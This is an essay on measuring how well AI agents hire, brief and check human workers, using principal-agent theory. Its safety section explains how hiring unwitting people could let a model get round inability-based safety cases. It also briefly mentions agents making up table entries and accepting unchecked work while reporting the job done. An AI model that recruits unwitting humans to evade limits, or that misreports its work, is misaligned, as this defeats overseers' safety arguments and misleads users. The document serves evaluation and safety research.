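# Measuring whether AI agents can specify, delegate and verify outsourced human work

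## Hiring people as a capability of AI agents

An AI agent that cannot do a piece of work may be able to pay a person to do it. To hire well, the agent has to divide its goal into tasks that strangers can do, write the instructions, decide whether the returned work is good enough, and combine the results. A model that fails at a task by itself may still have these skills. This matters for safety as well as for business, because developers sometimes defend releasing a model by showing what it cannot do.

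### How an agent hires someone

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software carries out its outputs as actions and feeds back the results. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes an agent as a model inside a control loop, with an interface to act through, a record of the current state and a set of permissions. The paper treats this whole configuration as the thing being tested, because changing the surrounding software can change the results even if the model stays the same. For example, whether a model can hire people depends on whether it has a funded account.

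The agent needs an account on a marketplace and a means of payment. It posts a task, and a worker replies and sends in a submission. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, lets software handle most of this. The requester (whoever posts and pays for the task) supplies a title, a description, a reward, a time limit and the number of workers wanted as fields in the task-creation command documented by AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm. The worker isn't paid until the requester approves the submission. According to AWS's *ApproveAssignment* reference page, approval sends the reward to the worker and a fee to Amazon, and it fails if the account holds too little money. The requester can also later approve work it had rejected.

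Marketplaces for skilled freelancers are opening up to agents too. In March 2026 Hayden Brown, Upwork's chief executive, told Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026) that agents were trying to create accounts and post jobs they could not do themselves. The volume was small, and Brown called the agents "not very good at it" because they lacked a clear understanding of the work. This is one executive's impression, given without figures, but it suggests that the problem was the agents' instructions rather than access or money. Five months later Upwork (2026) launched an official connection through which an AI assistant can post a job, shortlist freelancers and draft an offer from its user's account. One customer in the announcement says that any action that changes something still needs explicit confirmation, so in that setup a person and the agent share the requester's role.

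### Four stages and 200 shops

Suppose an agent must produce a checked table of opening hours, with a storefront photo, for 200 shops in one town. It can search the web but cannot visit the shops, so it pays workers $5 a shop, or $1,000 before fees. The task is realistic, since RentAHuman, a marketplace built for AI employers, advertises storefront inspections.

**Decomposition** is breaking the goal into tasks that separate workers can do. A task may need to cover several shops, because a worker may turn down $5 for a single shop at the edge of town but gladly take ten on one street. A typical failure is splitting up work that has to be checked together. If the agent pays one worker to photograph a shop's door and another to record the opening hours, nobody can confirm that the hours came from the door in the photo.

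**Specification** is writing the instructions, the acceptance conditions and the pay. A request for a shop's "opening hours" could mean the hours on the door, the hours on the website or whatever the shopkeeper says. The typical failure is to leave out something the agent knows and the worker does not. For example, an agent has been told to find regular weekly hours but leaves this out of the task, so a worker who visits in Christmas week copies down the holiday notice. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes the same error among people, in which an experienced person overestimates what a junior colleague knows and gives an under-specified order. The error also occurs when the workers are AI. In *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a main agent hands research tasks to fresh copies of the same model, which see only a written brief. Copies given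 only a bare task tended to search aimlessly or re-investigate settled facts, so the designers required each brief to include why the task matters, what is already known, what remains uncertain and which leads have failed.

**Verification** is deciding whether a submission is good enough to accept. Some workers will shirk, meaning they do less than they agreed to or fake the work. The typical failure is to pay for shirked work, such as a photo copied from an online map and hours the worker guessed. Tomašev and colleagues use "verifiability" for the difficulty and cost of checking an outcome, which ranges from easy for mathematical proofs to hard for open-ended research. Opening hours fall somewhere in between, and the photo is meant to make them easier to check. Sending a second worker to every shop would make faking harder, but it would double the bill to $2,000. An agent can also be too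 strict. For example, it might reject an honest report because the shop's website gives different hours, and so lose the information it hired the worker to collect.

**Integration** is combining the accepted work into the result that the goal requires. Workers write times in different formats, two of them disagree about the same bakery, and twelve shops have no submission. A typical failure is to fill those twelve rows with plausible guesses. The 2025 study *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* found that agents working alone made up entries and carried on when they struggled to extract data from images of bills. A reader of the finished 200-row table cannot tell which twelve shops nobody visited, so a tester has to compare the table with the shops themselves rather than rely on the agent's report that the job is complete.

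### Doing and delegating

In the shop example, doing the work and managing it are separate abilities. The agent cannot visit a shop, yet it might run the whole project well. An agent that reads signs and fills in tables perfectly may still write instructions that no stranger can follow.

Among people the gap is familiar. Alan Benson, Danielle Li and Kelly Shue studied sales staff at 214 firms. The best sellers were more likely to win promotion, and sales then tended to fall among the people they managed, according to NBER's *The Peter Principle Isn't Just Real, It's Costly* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. It would be a mistake to conclude that skill at selling makes someone a worse manager. A firm that promotes on sales will take star sellers with little talent for managing, while a mediocre seller has to show that talent to get promoted at all. Among those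 promoted, the two skills can then look opposed even if selling ability helps a manager, as Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*

Their own experiment avoids the problem. They recruited 555 people, tested each one alone on the underlying tasks, and assigned every manager at random to four different three-person teams. In simplified notation, they modelled a team's output as

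G = γ_M X_M + γ_W X_W + ε

where X_M is the manager's own score on the tasks, X_W is the workers' combined score, the two γ terms are weights estimated from the data, and ε is whatever those scores leave unexplained. If the unexplained part is high in team after team under one manager, it counts as management skill. A manager one standard deviation better on this measure raised team performance by 0.22 standard deviations, with everyone's productive skill held constant. Good managers also made monitoring errors about half as often as others, which suggests that something close to verification accounts for part of the effect.

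Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Lost in Delegation*, with AI models as both requesters and workers. They gave batches of factual questions to four models from 2025. Each model either searched the web itself or had to pass the questions, one at a time, to fresh copies of itself that could search. Since the requester and worker were the same model, a gap between the two scores reflects the handover rather than a difference in ability.

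| Accuracy on 2025 economic growth figures | Working alone | Forced to delegate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-30B (Alibaba) | 0.39 | 0.44 |

GPT-5 was far ahead when it worked alone but slightly behind when it delegated, even though its workers were copies of the stronger model. GPT-5's score clearly dropped by a large amount, but the margins of error on the two delegated scores overlap, so the reversal is uncertain. Across the 32 combinations of model, dataset and period, forced delegation lowered accuracy in 21 and raised it in 10, six of them with Qwen.

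In one transcript, GPT-5 was asked for the release year of a 2026 novel called *The Night We Met* but told its worker to find the year of a song with that title. The worker answered that question correctly, so the final answer was wrong. In another, a worker reported the right year for a novel and the requesting model overruled it from memory, which is a failure of verification. Information was also lost when workers reported back. When a website blocked access, a model working alone received the error message and still answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly. Under forced delegation, the requesting model received only what its worker reported, and the figure was 54%.

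Training can improve delegation, at least between AI systems. Lan and colleagues trained a model on examples of good delegation and raised its score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, from 43.4 to 68.1. Better delegation cannot explain the whole gain, because the training data also covered the worker's side of the job and the untrained model had no comparable way to keep its working memory short.

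It is unclear how much of this applies to human workers. A person might ask whether the requester meant the book or the song, but might also get bored or copy a photo from the internet to earn $5.

### Why a missing skill may not make a model safe

An inability argument is a case that a model is safe because it lacks the skills needed to cause a given harm. Developers can use one in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a safety case built around an inability argument. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues (2024) set out the steps. A red team, whose members play the attacker, lists the strategies a model could use to cause the harm. The team then designs proxy tasks, safe stand-ins chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the strategies. The developer shows that the model fails even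 after extra training on the tasks, and argues that it will keep failing while in use. One of their sample proxy tasks is opening a Mechanical Turk account, as a stand-in for surviving and making money on the internet. This task does not test whether a model can brief a worker or check the worker's output.

The weakest step in the reasoning is the inference that a model cannot carry out the strategy because it fails the proxy task. This does not follow if the model can pay a person to do the missing step. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) noted early on, in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, that the user, other AI systems or hired crowdworkers can sometimes supply a capability that a model lacks.

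*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, distinguishes a system's contextual capabilities, which are what it can do right now with the resources at hand, from its reachable capabilities, which also include what it could do with resources it can obtain. The paper's example is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse to a calculator. An agent could similarly get a photograph of a storefront by paying someone to take it. But a person, unlike a calculator, may misunderstand the request or fake the result, so hired skills are reachable only for an agent that can delegate.

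An inability argument has to cover hiring. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni and colleagues (2024) list the assumptions behind such arguments, including that the developer has identified every relevant capability and that the tests cover them all. A test suite in which the model always works alone does not cover hiring. Balesni and colleagues also warn that it becomes hard to argue from a system's lack of resources once the system can acquire them itself.

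Hiring people adds most to an agent's abilities in physical work. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent that hires people gains their physical abilities, such as driving and moving objects. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) argues that marketplaces open to software remove much of the delay and risk that security analysts have long assumed attackers face when recruiting accomplices.

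Inability arguments can still hold despite this objection. Hiring takes money and willing workers, rare expertise may not be for sale to an anonymous client, and the agent still has to complete all four stages. A developer could give the model a budget and a pool of workers and show that it still fails. That would be much better evidence than a failure without hired help, but it depends on a sound measure of delegation.

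### Workers who do not know

Hired help may also be easier to get when the worker does not know what the work is for. An unwitting worker does not know the larger goal the task serves, or does not know that the requester is an AI. A worker can know one of these things without knowing the other. For example, someone photographing shops may know that an AI agent posted the job but not know whether the results will go into a tourist guide or to a burglar who wants to know when the shops are empty. Another worker may know about the tourist guide but believe the requester is a person at the town hall.

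Workers' ignorance of the goal matters most for inability arguments, because a worker who cannot see a harmful purpose has little reason to refuse. Human requesters can exploit this too, and ordinary employers often leave out a task's purpose without meaning any harm. Tomašev and colleagues use a term from organisation theory, the zone of indifference, for the range of instructions that people carry out without scrutiny once they accept an authority. A requester can split a goal into tasks that each fall inside that zone, even when the goal as a whole falls far outside it. However, Lan and colleagues found that AI workers do better when they know why a task matters. If this is also true of people, a requester who hides the purpose has to leave useful information out of the brief and will probably get worse work.

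When workers do not know that the requester is an AI, other questions arise, such as what they have consented to and who is responsible for the instructions. In a well-known 2023 case, a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit did not know that a request came from an AI model. Testers need to record both what workers knew about the goal and whether they knew the requester was an AI, because workers who know that an AI is giving the instructions may read them more warily, whatever the goal.

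### Holding the workers fixed

Finding and vetting workers is a separate skill from those used in the four stages. An agent may write excellent instructions but hire an unreliable person, or write poor ones and still get good results because the worker is conscientious. To keep luck and recruiting skill from affecting the comparison, a tester can give every requester, human or AI, the same pool of workers and the same budget. This only partly works on a live marketplace, because the job post affects who responds. For the same 200 shops, a vague offer of $5 a shop will attract different people than a precise one.

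## What principal-agent theory tells a tester to measure

Principal-agent theory is the branch of economics that deals with hiring someone whose interests differ from the employer's and whose work is hard to observe. Economists developed it to explain insurance policies, sharecropping and employment contracts, but it also fits an AI agent that pays strangers to visit shops. In the theory, the "principal" is whoever hires and the "agent" is whoever does the work, so the AI agent here is the principal. The terms "requester" and "worker" avoid this confusion.

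If a tester knows what a visit costs the worker and how reliable the checks are, they can use the theory to calculate how much checking is enough. They can then see whether an AI requester checks too little or wastes money by checking too much.

### Hidden action and hidden information

In *The Economics of Agency* (1984), Arrow distinguished hidden action from hidden information. An action is hidden when the requester cannot see what the worker does, such as whether they went to the shop or copied a photo from an online map. Economists often call this problem moral hazard, a term from insurance, where a driver with full cover may take less care. Information is hidden when the worker knows something the requester does not, such as that the bakery closed down last month.

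The requester has to give the worker a reason to make an effort when the action is hidden, and a reason to tell the truth when the information is hidden. A good test includes temptations both to skip the work and to lie about what the worker found. For example, a tester could include some shops whose photos are easy to find online and others that have closed without any notice online. An agent that only examines photos might catch the copied ones but believe a worker who falsely reports that a shop has shut.

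### How much checking is enough

Suppose that each shop pays $5, an honest visit costs the worker $3 of effort, and faking a report costs nothing. The requester checks a randomly chosen share p of the reports. When it checks a fake, it catches it with probability s (the detection rate) and withholds the pay. An honest worker clears $2, while a worker who fakes can expect 5(1 − ps). Honesty pays when

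5 − 3 ≥ 5(1 − ps), which means ps ≥ 3/5.

If s is 0.8, the requester has to check 75% of the reports. The share changes a great deal with the circumstances. Each row below the first changes one thing:

| Situation | Share to check | Shops out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| $5 a shop, only the pay at stake | 75% | 150 |
| A caught worker also loses $10 of future work | 25% | 50 |
| The requester wrongly rejects 10% of the honest work it checks | 86% | 172 |
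| Pay falls to $4 | 94% | 188 |
| Ten shops in one job, $50 or nothing | 11% | 22 |

The first four rows follow from one formula:

p ≥ c / [(w + L)(s − f)]

Here c is the cost of honest effort, w is the pay, L is the future work that a rejected worker loses, and f is the false rejection rate. Because of the term s − f, a requester cannot make up for poor judgement by being strict. If it rejects honest and fake reports equally often, workers have no reason to be honest, however much it checks.

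Whether workers are honest depends on pay as well as checking. With a detection rate of 0.8 and no future work at stake, no amount of checking makes honest work the better choice if the job pays less than $3.75. People would still take the job at $3.50, but they would do better by faking the work. *Further Topics in Moral Hazard* (Rasmusen, 2005) describes the efficiency wage, a deliberately high wage that employers offer when incentives matter a lot. It works partly because a well-paid worker has more to lose.

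The best combination of pay and checking depends on what a check costs. If each check is a second visit for $5, the cheapest arrangement that keeps the worker honest is to pay about $4.33 and check 87% of the reports, for a total of $8.66 a shop. Paying $5 and checking 75% costs $8.75, only nine cents more. But if a $1 phone call does the same job, the requester should pay $3.75 and check every report. So a tester should change the price of a check and see whether the pay the agent offers and the share of reports it checks move in the right direction, rather than score the agent against a fixed checking rate.

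The last row of the table bundles ten shops into one job that pays $50 only if every checked report passes. A worker who fakes all ten has about a 60% chance of getting caught, so faking loses them about $30 in expected pay, which matches the $30 of effort it saves. *Optimal Contracting with Costly State Verification, with an Application to Crowdsourcing* (Bohren and Kravitz, 2016) recommends bundling for this reason. Its example is a website that hires people to look for objectionable images, where looking costs a worker 0.02 per image and 95% of the images are fine. The site sends some images to a second worker and compares the answers. Someone who approves everything without looking will be right 95% of the time, so the site has to pay about 0.04 per image to make looking worthwhile. Bundling ten images brings this down to almost 0.02.

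Bundling has a cost for honest workers, which doesn't appear in their example because workers there never get an image wrong if they look at it. In the shop job, if the requester wrongly rejects 10% of the honest work it checks, about one honest worker in ten loses the whole $50.

All these calculations assume that workers believe the requester. Once workers are honest, checks cost money and find nothing, so the requester is tempted to stop checking, and workers who expect that will start faking. Bohren and Kravitz study a related problem, in which the site can hide the second worker's answer. The cheap contract pays workers only when the site has checked them and the answers match, so a dishonest site could avoid paying by pretending it never checked. If workers cannot rule this out, the site has to use a different contract, and the cost of a single image rises to about 0.10. A tester should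 therefore look at what an agent tells its workers about checking and whether it does what it said.

### Which reports to check

Some reports deserve more checking than others. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, analysed a case of hidden information in which only one party, such as a firm that has borrowed money, knows how well its project went. The lender can find out, but only at a cost. Under the best fixed rule, the firm pays a set amount C if the outcome y is at or above some threshold γ, and verification happens only if

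y < γ.

Ordinary debt works roughly this way. A firm could gain by falsely claiming that it can't afford to pay, but not by falsely claiming that it can, so a lender has little need to inspect the accounts of a firm that pays in full.

A requester should therefore check the reports that would benefit the worker if they were false. Suppose a worker who finds a shop permanently closed still earns $5 but does not have to record its opening hours. The worker then has an incentive to report open shops as closed, and an agent that spreads its checks evenly over all 200 reports wastes some of those checks. A tester can count how many of the agent's checks go to "closed" reports and how many go to reports that merely look untidy.

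Townsend also found that random verification can work better than his fixed rule. If the lender verifies every claim of a bad outcome, lying becomes much worse for the firm than telling the truth, which is more deterrence than the lender needs. The lender can verify a little less often, save money and still keep the firm honest. Townsend called this a major criticism of the fixed scheme and cited bank and tax audits as real examples of random checking. His model assumes that a check always reveals the truth, whereas the shop requester misses one fake in five.

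### What pay should depend on

A requester usually sees more than the finished work. It may have the time and place of a photo, the worker's messages and the shop's website. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out which of these should affect pay. Let a be the worker's effort, x the outcome and y some additional evidence. The evidence is useless for setting pay when the probability of seeing x and y together can be split as

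f(x, y | a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a).

If the joint probability of the outcome x and another signal y splits into two factors, and effort appears only in the factor that involves x alone, then anyone who already knows x learns nothing more about effort from y. If the probability does not split this way, a contract that uses y can make both sides better off. Holmstrom's example is a repairman whose machine breaks down. He should earn more if the failed part was outside his control than if it was one he was supposed to look after.

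In the shop example, suppose the opening hours a worker reports disagree with the shop's website. The worker might have faked them, but if the photo shows a handwritten notice with the new hours, the disagreement is no longer evidence against the worker and the requester should pay. Whether the shop opens on Sundays depends on the shopkeeper, so it should not affect pay. A tester could give an agent pairs of submissions that differ in only one piece of evidence. A good requester changes its decision when, and only when, that evidence bears on the worker's effort.

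In Holmstrom's model, even casual supervision has some value. The model does not quantify that value and leaves out the cost of collecting the evidence, so an agent that skips an expensive signal has not necessarily made a mistake. The result also depends on workers disliking risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) showed that monitoring brings no gain when the worker is indifferent to risk, because the contract can then place the project's gains and losses on the worker. Someone earning $5 a shop cannot absorb those losses. Bohren and Kravitz assume workers who are indifferent to risk but never owe the requester money, and monitoring is valuable in their model.

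### Work that nobody measures

If workers know that the requester examines the photo, they will take care over the photo. They may be less careful about copying the lunch break from the notice on the door. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this problem with the example of teachers whose pay depends on test scores, and who might neglect curiosity and creative thinking as a result. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, their formula for the best bonus on a measured task simplifies to

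α = B₁ − B₂(C₁₂/C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the requester of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. The fraction C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort the unmeasured task loses for each extra unit spent on the measured one. Suppose an extra minute on the photo is worth 50 cents, an extra minute reading the notice is worth 80 cents, and each extra minute on the photo takes half a minute from the notice. The bonus should then be 50 − 40 = 10 cents a minute, far less than the photo's 50-cent value. If each extra minute on the photo took a full minute from the notice, the formula would give a negative number, and the requester should not reward the photo at all.

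Holmström and Milgrom use this to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage. Home remodelling contracts, for example, seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, perhaps because it would lead builders to give less attention to detail. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström describes how his work moved from narrow models of pay for performance towards multitasking employees and firms that rely heavily on non-financial instruments.

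Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do a reasonable job without a bonus, and a fixed wage only works if that is true. In the shop example, a worker who cares only about money would fake every report if the requester never checked. The requester therefore has to check enough to deter faking without teaching workers to satisfy only the check. One way is to check different parts of the report unpredictably and withhold the whole payment if any part is bad, as Bohren and Kravitz suggest for chores with several components. This does not help with qualities that nobody can check.

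The other remedy is to change how tasks are grouped into jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer with two workers should give the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other, and give the first worker stronger incentives. An agent that applied this too literally would send one person for the photo and another for the hours, which is the decomposition error described earlier. The advice makes more sense for tasks that do not provide evidence for each other, such as recording a shop's hours and judging whether it would appeal to tourists.

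Some evidence from simulation suggests that pay changes what AI workers do. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) built an artificial job market in which language models bid for work or spend a round training. The models trained more when they were paid according to the quality of their work than when they were paid a flat fee. But the simulation scored quality directly, so the workers had no unmeasured part of the job to neglect, and the models acted as workers rather than requesters.

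To test whether an AI requester notices neglect, a tester can supply a first batch of submissions with excellent photos and carelessly recorded hours. The agent should change its instructions or checks before it pays for a second batch. The tester also needs to score parts of the work that the agent never checked, because the agent's own acceptance figures will look fine when workers have learned to pass its checks and neglect the rest.

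### Confusion is not shirking

Principal-agent theory mostly assumes that workers understand the job and decide whether to do it, but many failures come from workers who try to do the job and misunderstand it. The worker who copied a holiday notice in Christmas week had made the trip and put in the $3 of effort. If the agent checked more reports, it would only reject more workers like this one, and they would not learn from a threat of lost work that it wanted the regular hours.

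Unclear instructions also weaken the worker's incentive to do honest work. To a worker, losing $5 because of an ambiguous brief is the same as any other false rejection. If ambiguity leads the requester to reject 10% of the honest work it checks, the share it must check rises from 75% to 86%, because honest effort now pays less on average.

A tester can separate shirking from confusion by changing the incentives and the instructions independently. If errors fall when pay and checking rise but the brief stays the same, shirking probably caused them. If improving only the brief reduces errors, confusion is the more likely cause. The separation is imperfect, since better pay may make people read more carefully and a clearer brief may reduce the effort the job takes.

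### What an AI requester can threaten

The theory also assumes that the requester can carry out its threats and will keep its promises. Holmstrom observed that a firm keeps its unwritten promises to employees because it cares about its reputation in the labour market. An AI agent using a new account may have no reputation to protect. It may also have no legal standing to recover money from a worker, and a worker who is caught can leave, which is why Bohren and Kravitz treat withheld pay as the harshest penalty on a crowdsourcing platform. The $10 of lost future work in the shop example exists only if the agent will hire again or the marketplace shows rejections to other requesters. Without that $10 loss, the required share rises from 25% back to 75%.

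A worker who thinks there is a 20% chance that an unknown AI will never pay, even for good work, values the $5 at only $4, so the requester would have to check 94% of the reports. An AI requester could therefore get worse work than a person with the same brief and budget because workers trust it less.

For this reason, a comparison between human and AI requesters should give both the same account history or vary it deliberately. It also helps to record which penalties or rewards an agent relies on. An agent that threatens to sue over $5 has misunderstood its position. Offering repeat work to reliable people is an incentive it does control, provided it has the money to pay them.

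### The AI in the middle

The user who asked for the table of opening hours is a principal, the AI is the user's agent, and the worker is the AI's agent. This adds a second problem to the worker's incentives, because the AI decides how much to check but the user suffers from the mistakes.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, modelled a similar arrangement with the roles reversed. An employee can do a task or hand it to an AI, and chooses how carefully to check the result, while an institution bears most of the consequences. In their illustrative numbers, the employee succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The employee gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, so handing the task over without checking lowers the employee's expected payoff by 1.4. The employee still benefits if the effort saved is worth more than 1.4. The institution gains 14 from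 success and loses 12 from failure, so its expected payoff falls by 2.6. It counts only 30% of the effort saved, which is at most 1.5 because that effort is never worth more than 5. The institution would therefore always prefer the employee to do the task rather than hand it over unchecked.

In this model, the employee's best choice is also either to do all the work by hand or to delegate all of it, and a tiny difference in the ability to catch errors can switch which is best. These results assume a rational decision-maker and use invented numbers, so a language model may not behave this way. They are still a reason to test an AI requester at several levels of difficulty, because it might suddenly stop checking when checking takes slightly more effort.

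An AI that gets credit for finishing could accept all 200 reports and tell the user the job is done. To test for this, the tester can keep the same workers but tell the agent that wrong entries cost the user more. An agent serving the user should become more willing to pay for checks. It should also say which entries it left unchecked.

### The "Intelligent AI Delegation" framework

Tomašev and colleagues make the most detailed attempt to turn this theory into rules for AI systems. Under their framework, a requester should keep reassessing what workers can do, reassign work when something goes wrong and leave a record that others can audit. They add that the market should let workers bid for tasks and should not depend on too few suppliers.

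Their most useful idea for a tester is "contract-first decomposition". A requester should hand over a task only if it can verify the outcome precisely, and should keep dividing any task that is too subjective or costly to check. This links decomposition and verification, which a test might otherwise score separately. But multitask theory suggests that if an agent keeps dividing a job into parts it can check, no task may cover the qualities of the whole. For example, 200 entries could each be correct and still leave out a street of shops that the user cared about.

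The framework also lets a deposit replace the threat of losing future work. The worker puts down the deposit before starting, and the system treats the job as successful unless the requester challenges it within a set period by putting down a matching sum, which discourages false challenges. If they cannot settle the dispute, a panel of people or AI systems decides who gets the money. In the shop example, a $10 deposit would have the same effect as $10 of future work, cutting the required checking from 75% to 25%, and it would still work if the person planned to disappear afterwards. Tomašev and colleagues also want contracts to protect workers by compensating them for cancelled tasks and allowing renegotiation after unexpected events, which the simple checking formula leaves out.

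In the framework, responsibility passes along the chain of contracts, so the user holds the AI responsible for everything it accepted, and the AI has to seek redress from the worker. The user therefore needs to know how well the AI checks other people's work, which a tester can measure by planting fake reports among real ones. The framework also recognizes that negotiating, writing contracts and verifying take time and effort, so an agent should do tasks below a certain level of complexity itself. A test could include a few such tasks and count how often the agent hires someone anyway.

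*Intelligent AI Delegation* is a proposal without experiments, so it gives no detection rates and does not compare agents that follow its rules with agents that do not. Some of its preferred checks would do little to verify physical work. A cryptographic proof can show that a program ran correctly, but not that somebody stood outside a bakery and read the sign. Deposits are also untested here, and an honest person might reasonably refuse to give an unknown AI a $10 deposit for a job that nets $2.

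## How to score each stage of delegation

The formulas of principal-agent theory need inputs such as the detection rate, which a tester can only get by measuring the agent, because they can't be worked out from the finished product. A bad table of shop hours could come from a missing task, a vague brief, careless checking or sloppy editing, and an agent can delegate poorly and still produce a good one. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let eleven AI models hand parts of their tasks to one another and varied what each model could find out about the others. The share of handovers that went to the best-suited model ranged from 7.5% to 29.5%, but the quality of the final results barely changed. One likely reason is that the models seldom delegated. When they had no information about the others, they averaged less than one handover for every two tasks.

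The tester scores a stage separately by fixing its input and measuring its output. Some of the scores below come from published evaluations, mostly of AI systems working with other AI systems. Others are proposals for testing agents that hire people.

| Stage | Score | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Share of the goal's requirements that some task covers | Published for AI planners |
| Decomposition | Share of tasks a qualified stranger can do without further context | Proposal |
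| Specification | Success of competent workers who see only the agent's instructions, against expert-written instructions | Adapted from published experiments |
| Verification | Detection and false rejection rates on planted submissions | Published for software and citations |
| Integration | Quality of the final product when every accepted piece is correct | Proposal |
| Whole project | Success per dollar and per hour, against the AI alone and a human requester | Cost measure published, human-requester comparison proposed |

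### Decomposition

*EffGen* (2026) defines coverage as the share of requirements that at least one task would meet, and sets a target of more than 90%. An expert should list the requirements before seeing the agent's plan, and a second person can then match the plan's tasks to them. For the 200 shops, the list might include hours for all seven days, any lunch break, a legible photo, and a photo and hours from the same visit.

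The score depends heavily on how strictly the tester matches tasks to requirements. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) counts a step as covered if at least half of its main words appear in the model's plan. By that rule, a small model, Qwen-2.5 14B, covered 54.8% of the steps people had written for 20 grid-world tasks. But the rule can penalise a model for writing "fetch" where the answer key has "pick up". In *AutoEval* (2025), two larger models covered more than 93% of the stages people had defined for 93 smartphone tasks. The two results are hard to compare because the models, tasks and matching methods all differ.

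A stronger check is whether perfect answers to all the tasks would be enough to finish the job. *STaD* (2026) gives a model the intermediate steps of a problem with their answers, but not the original question, and asks for the final answer. The model succeeded on 87.5% of one set of maths problems and about 99% of two other sets. For the shops, a tester could write a perfect answer to every task in the agent's plan and ask an expert to build the table from them. If the plan leaves out a street, the expert won't be able to finish the table.

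A plan with a single task, "make the table", covers everything, so the tester also needs to measure the share of tasks that could be done by a stranger who has the necessary skills and equipment but knows nothing about the wider goal. The tester can give each task to three such people and count it as doable if at least two complete it. Tomašev and colleagues use "contextuality" for the amount of outside history and circumstances a task depends on, and note that context-free tasks are easier to hand to less trusted workers.

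Having people read the tasks costs less than having them do the tasks. For *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), three PhD-level annotators checked 141 task descriptions for whether they were self-contained and for two other properties, and about 96% passed. However, readers may miss an ambiguity that someone doing the task would notice, such as which "opening hours" to report when a shop has two different signs.

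Helpful workers can inflate this score. In *LLM-BabyBench* (2025), a model splits a mission into steps for a bot that can find its own way around obstacles. The model gets credit for little more than restating "go to the blue key" as a step, because the bot works out the rest. A resourceful person can likewise make a poor plan succeed. The score can also mislead because a stranger may fail when the task is badly worded rather than badly divided. To check for this, an expert can rewrite the failed task without changing what it asks for. If a new stranger then succeeds, the fault was in the specification.

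### Specification

The specification score compares how often competent workers succeed when they see only the agent's instructions with how often they succeed using an expert's. The tester gives the agent and the expert the same list of tasks, so that decomposition cannot affect the result. Workers who have passed a short qualification test then receive either the agent's or the expert's instructions at random, for the same pay. If 72% succeed with the agent's instructions and 90% with the expert's, the success rate is 18 percentage points lower with the agent's. If only 75% succeed with the expert's instructions, most of the failures with the agent's come from the difficulty of the work.

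The best model for this test is an experiment in *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues, 2021), in which Mechanical Turk participants explained visual puzzles to each other. A "describer" saw worked examples and wrote instructions, and a "builder" tried to solve a new instance from the text alone. For 354 of the 400 puzzles (88%), at least one description led another person to the right answer, but the average success rate among builders was only about 50%. An agent that gets one chance to write a brief should be compared with the 50%, because the 88% came from many attempts and describers could read earlier descriptions whose writers had passed a check. Even the 50% slightly overstates the writers' success, because the researchers discarded a description if its own writer could not solve the puzzle.

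An expert's brief is a useful comparison for an agent's, but not an upper limit on how good the agent's can be. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents packs of general instructions for doing a type of work. Packs written by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. When three of the agents wrote their own packs, they did 8 to 12 points worse than with no pack. Some packs gave bad advice, but some agents also never opened theirs, and others spent effort on writing that they needed for the task. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later had a model test and revise its packs before using them. On 83 SkillsBench tasks, the revised packs reached a success rate of 60.7%, against 56.4% for the human-written ones.

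A tester therefore has to decide whether the agent may try out its instructions first, and should count the cost of any trial. In the shop example, a $50 pilot with ten shops could reveal that workers are copying down holiday notices. The expert should be allowed to run the same kind of trial.

Competent workers can guess what a bad brief meant, which weakens this score as it does the stranger test. For example, most people would assume that "opening hours" means the regular hours. The tester should include cases where the natural guess is wrong, such as a shop whose door shows only the Christmas hours.

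### Verification

To score verification, the tester plants submissions already known to be good or bad and records which ones the agent accepts. The detection rate is the share of bad submissions the agent rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of good ones it rejects. Neither rate means much alone because, for example, an agent that rejects everything has a perfect detection rate.

This failure occurs in practice. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write programs that check whether an AI agent has completed a task, then ran each program on hidden solutions, some valid and some not. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. In the records the researchers analysed, about nine in ten false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their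 task. One program, which GPT-6 Astra wrote for a bank's customer-service task, rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted actions left out a harmless look-up. The model had never checked that its program would accept a complete correct solution.

Yin and colleagues combine the two rates into one score by adding the percentage of valid solutions accepted to the percentage of invalid ones rejected, then subtracting 100. When the checker always reaches a decision, this equals the detection rate minus the false rejection rate, which also determines how much checking is needed to keep workers honest. A checker that rejects everything scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 62, when all the models ran in the same software. Changing the software raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 54 to 66 and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's from 53 to 26.

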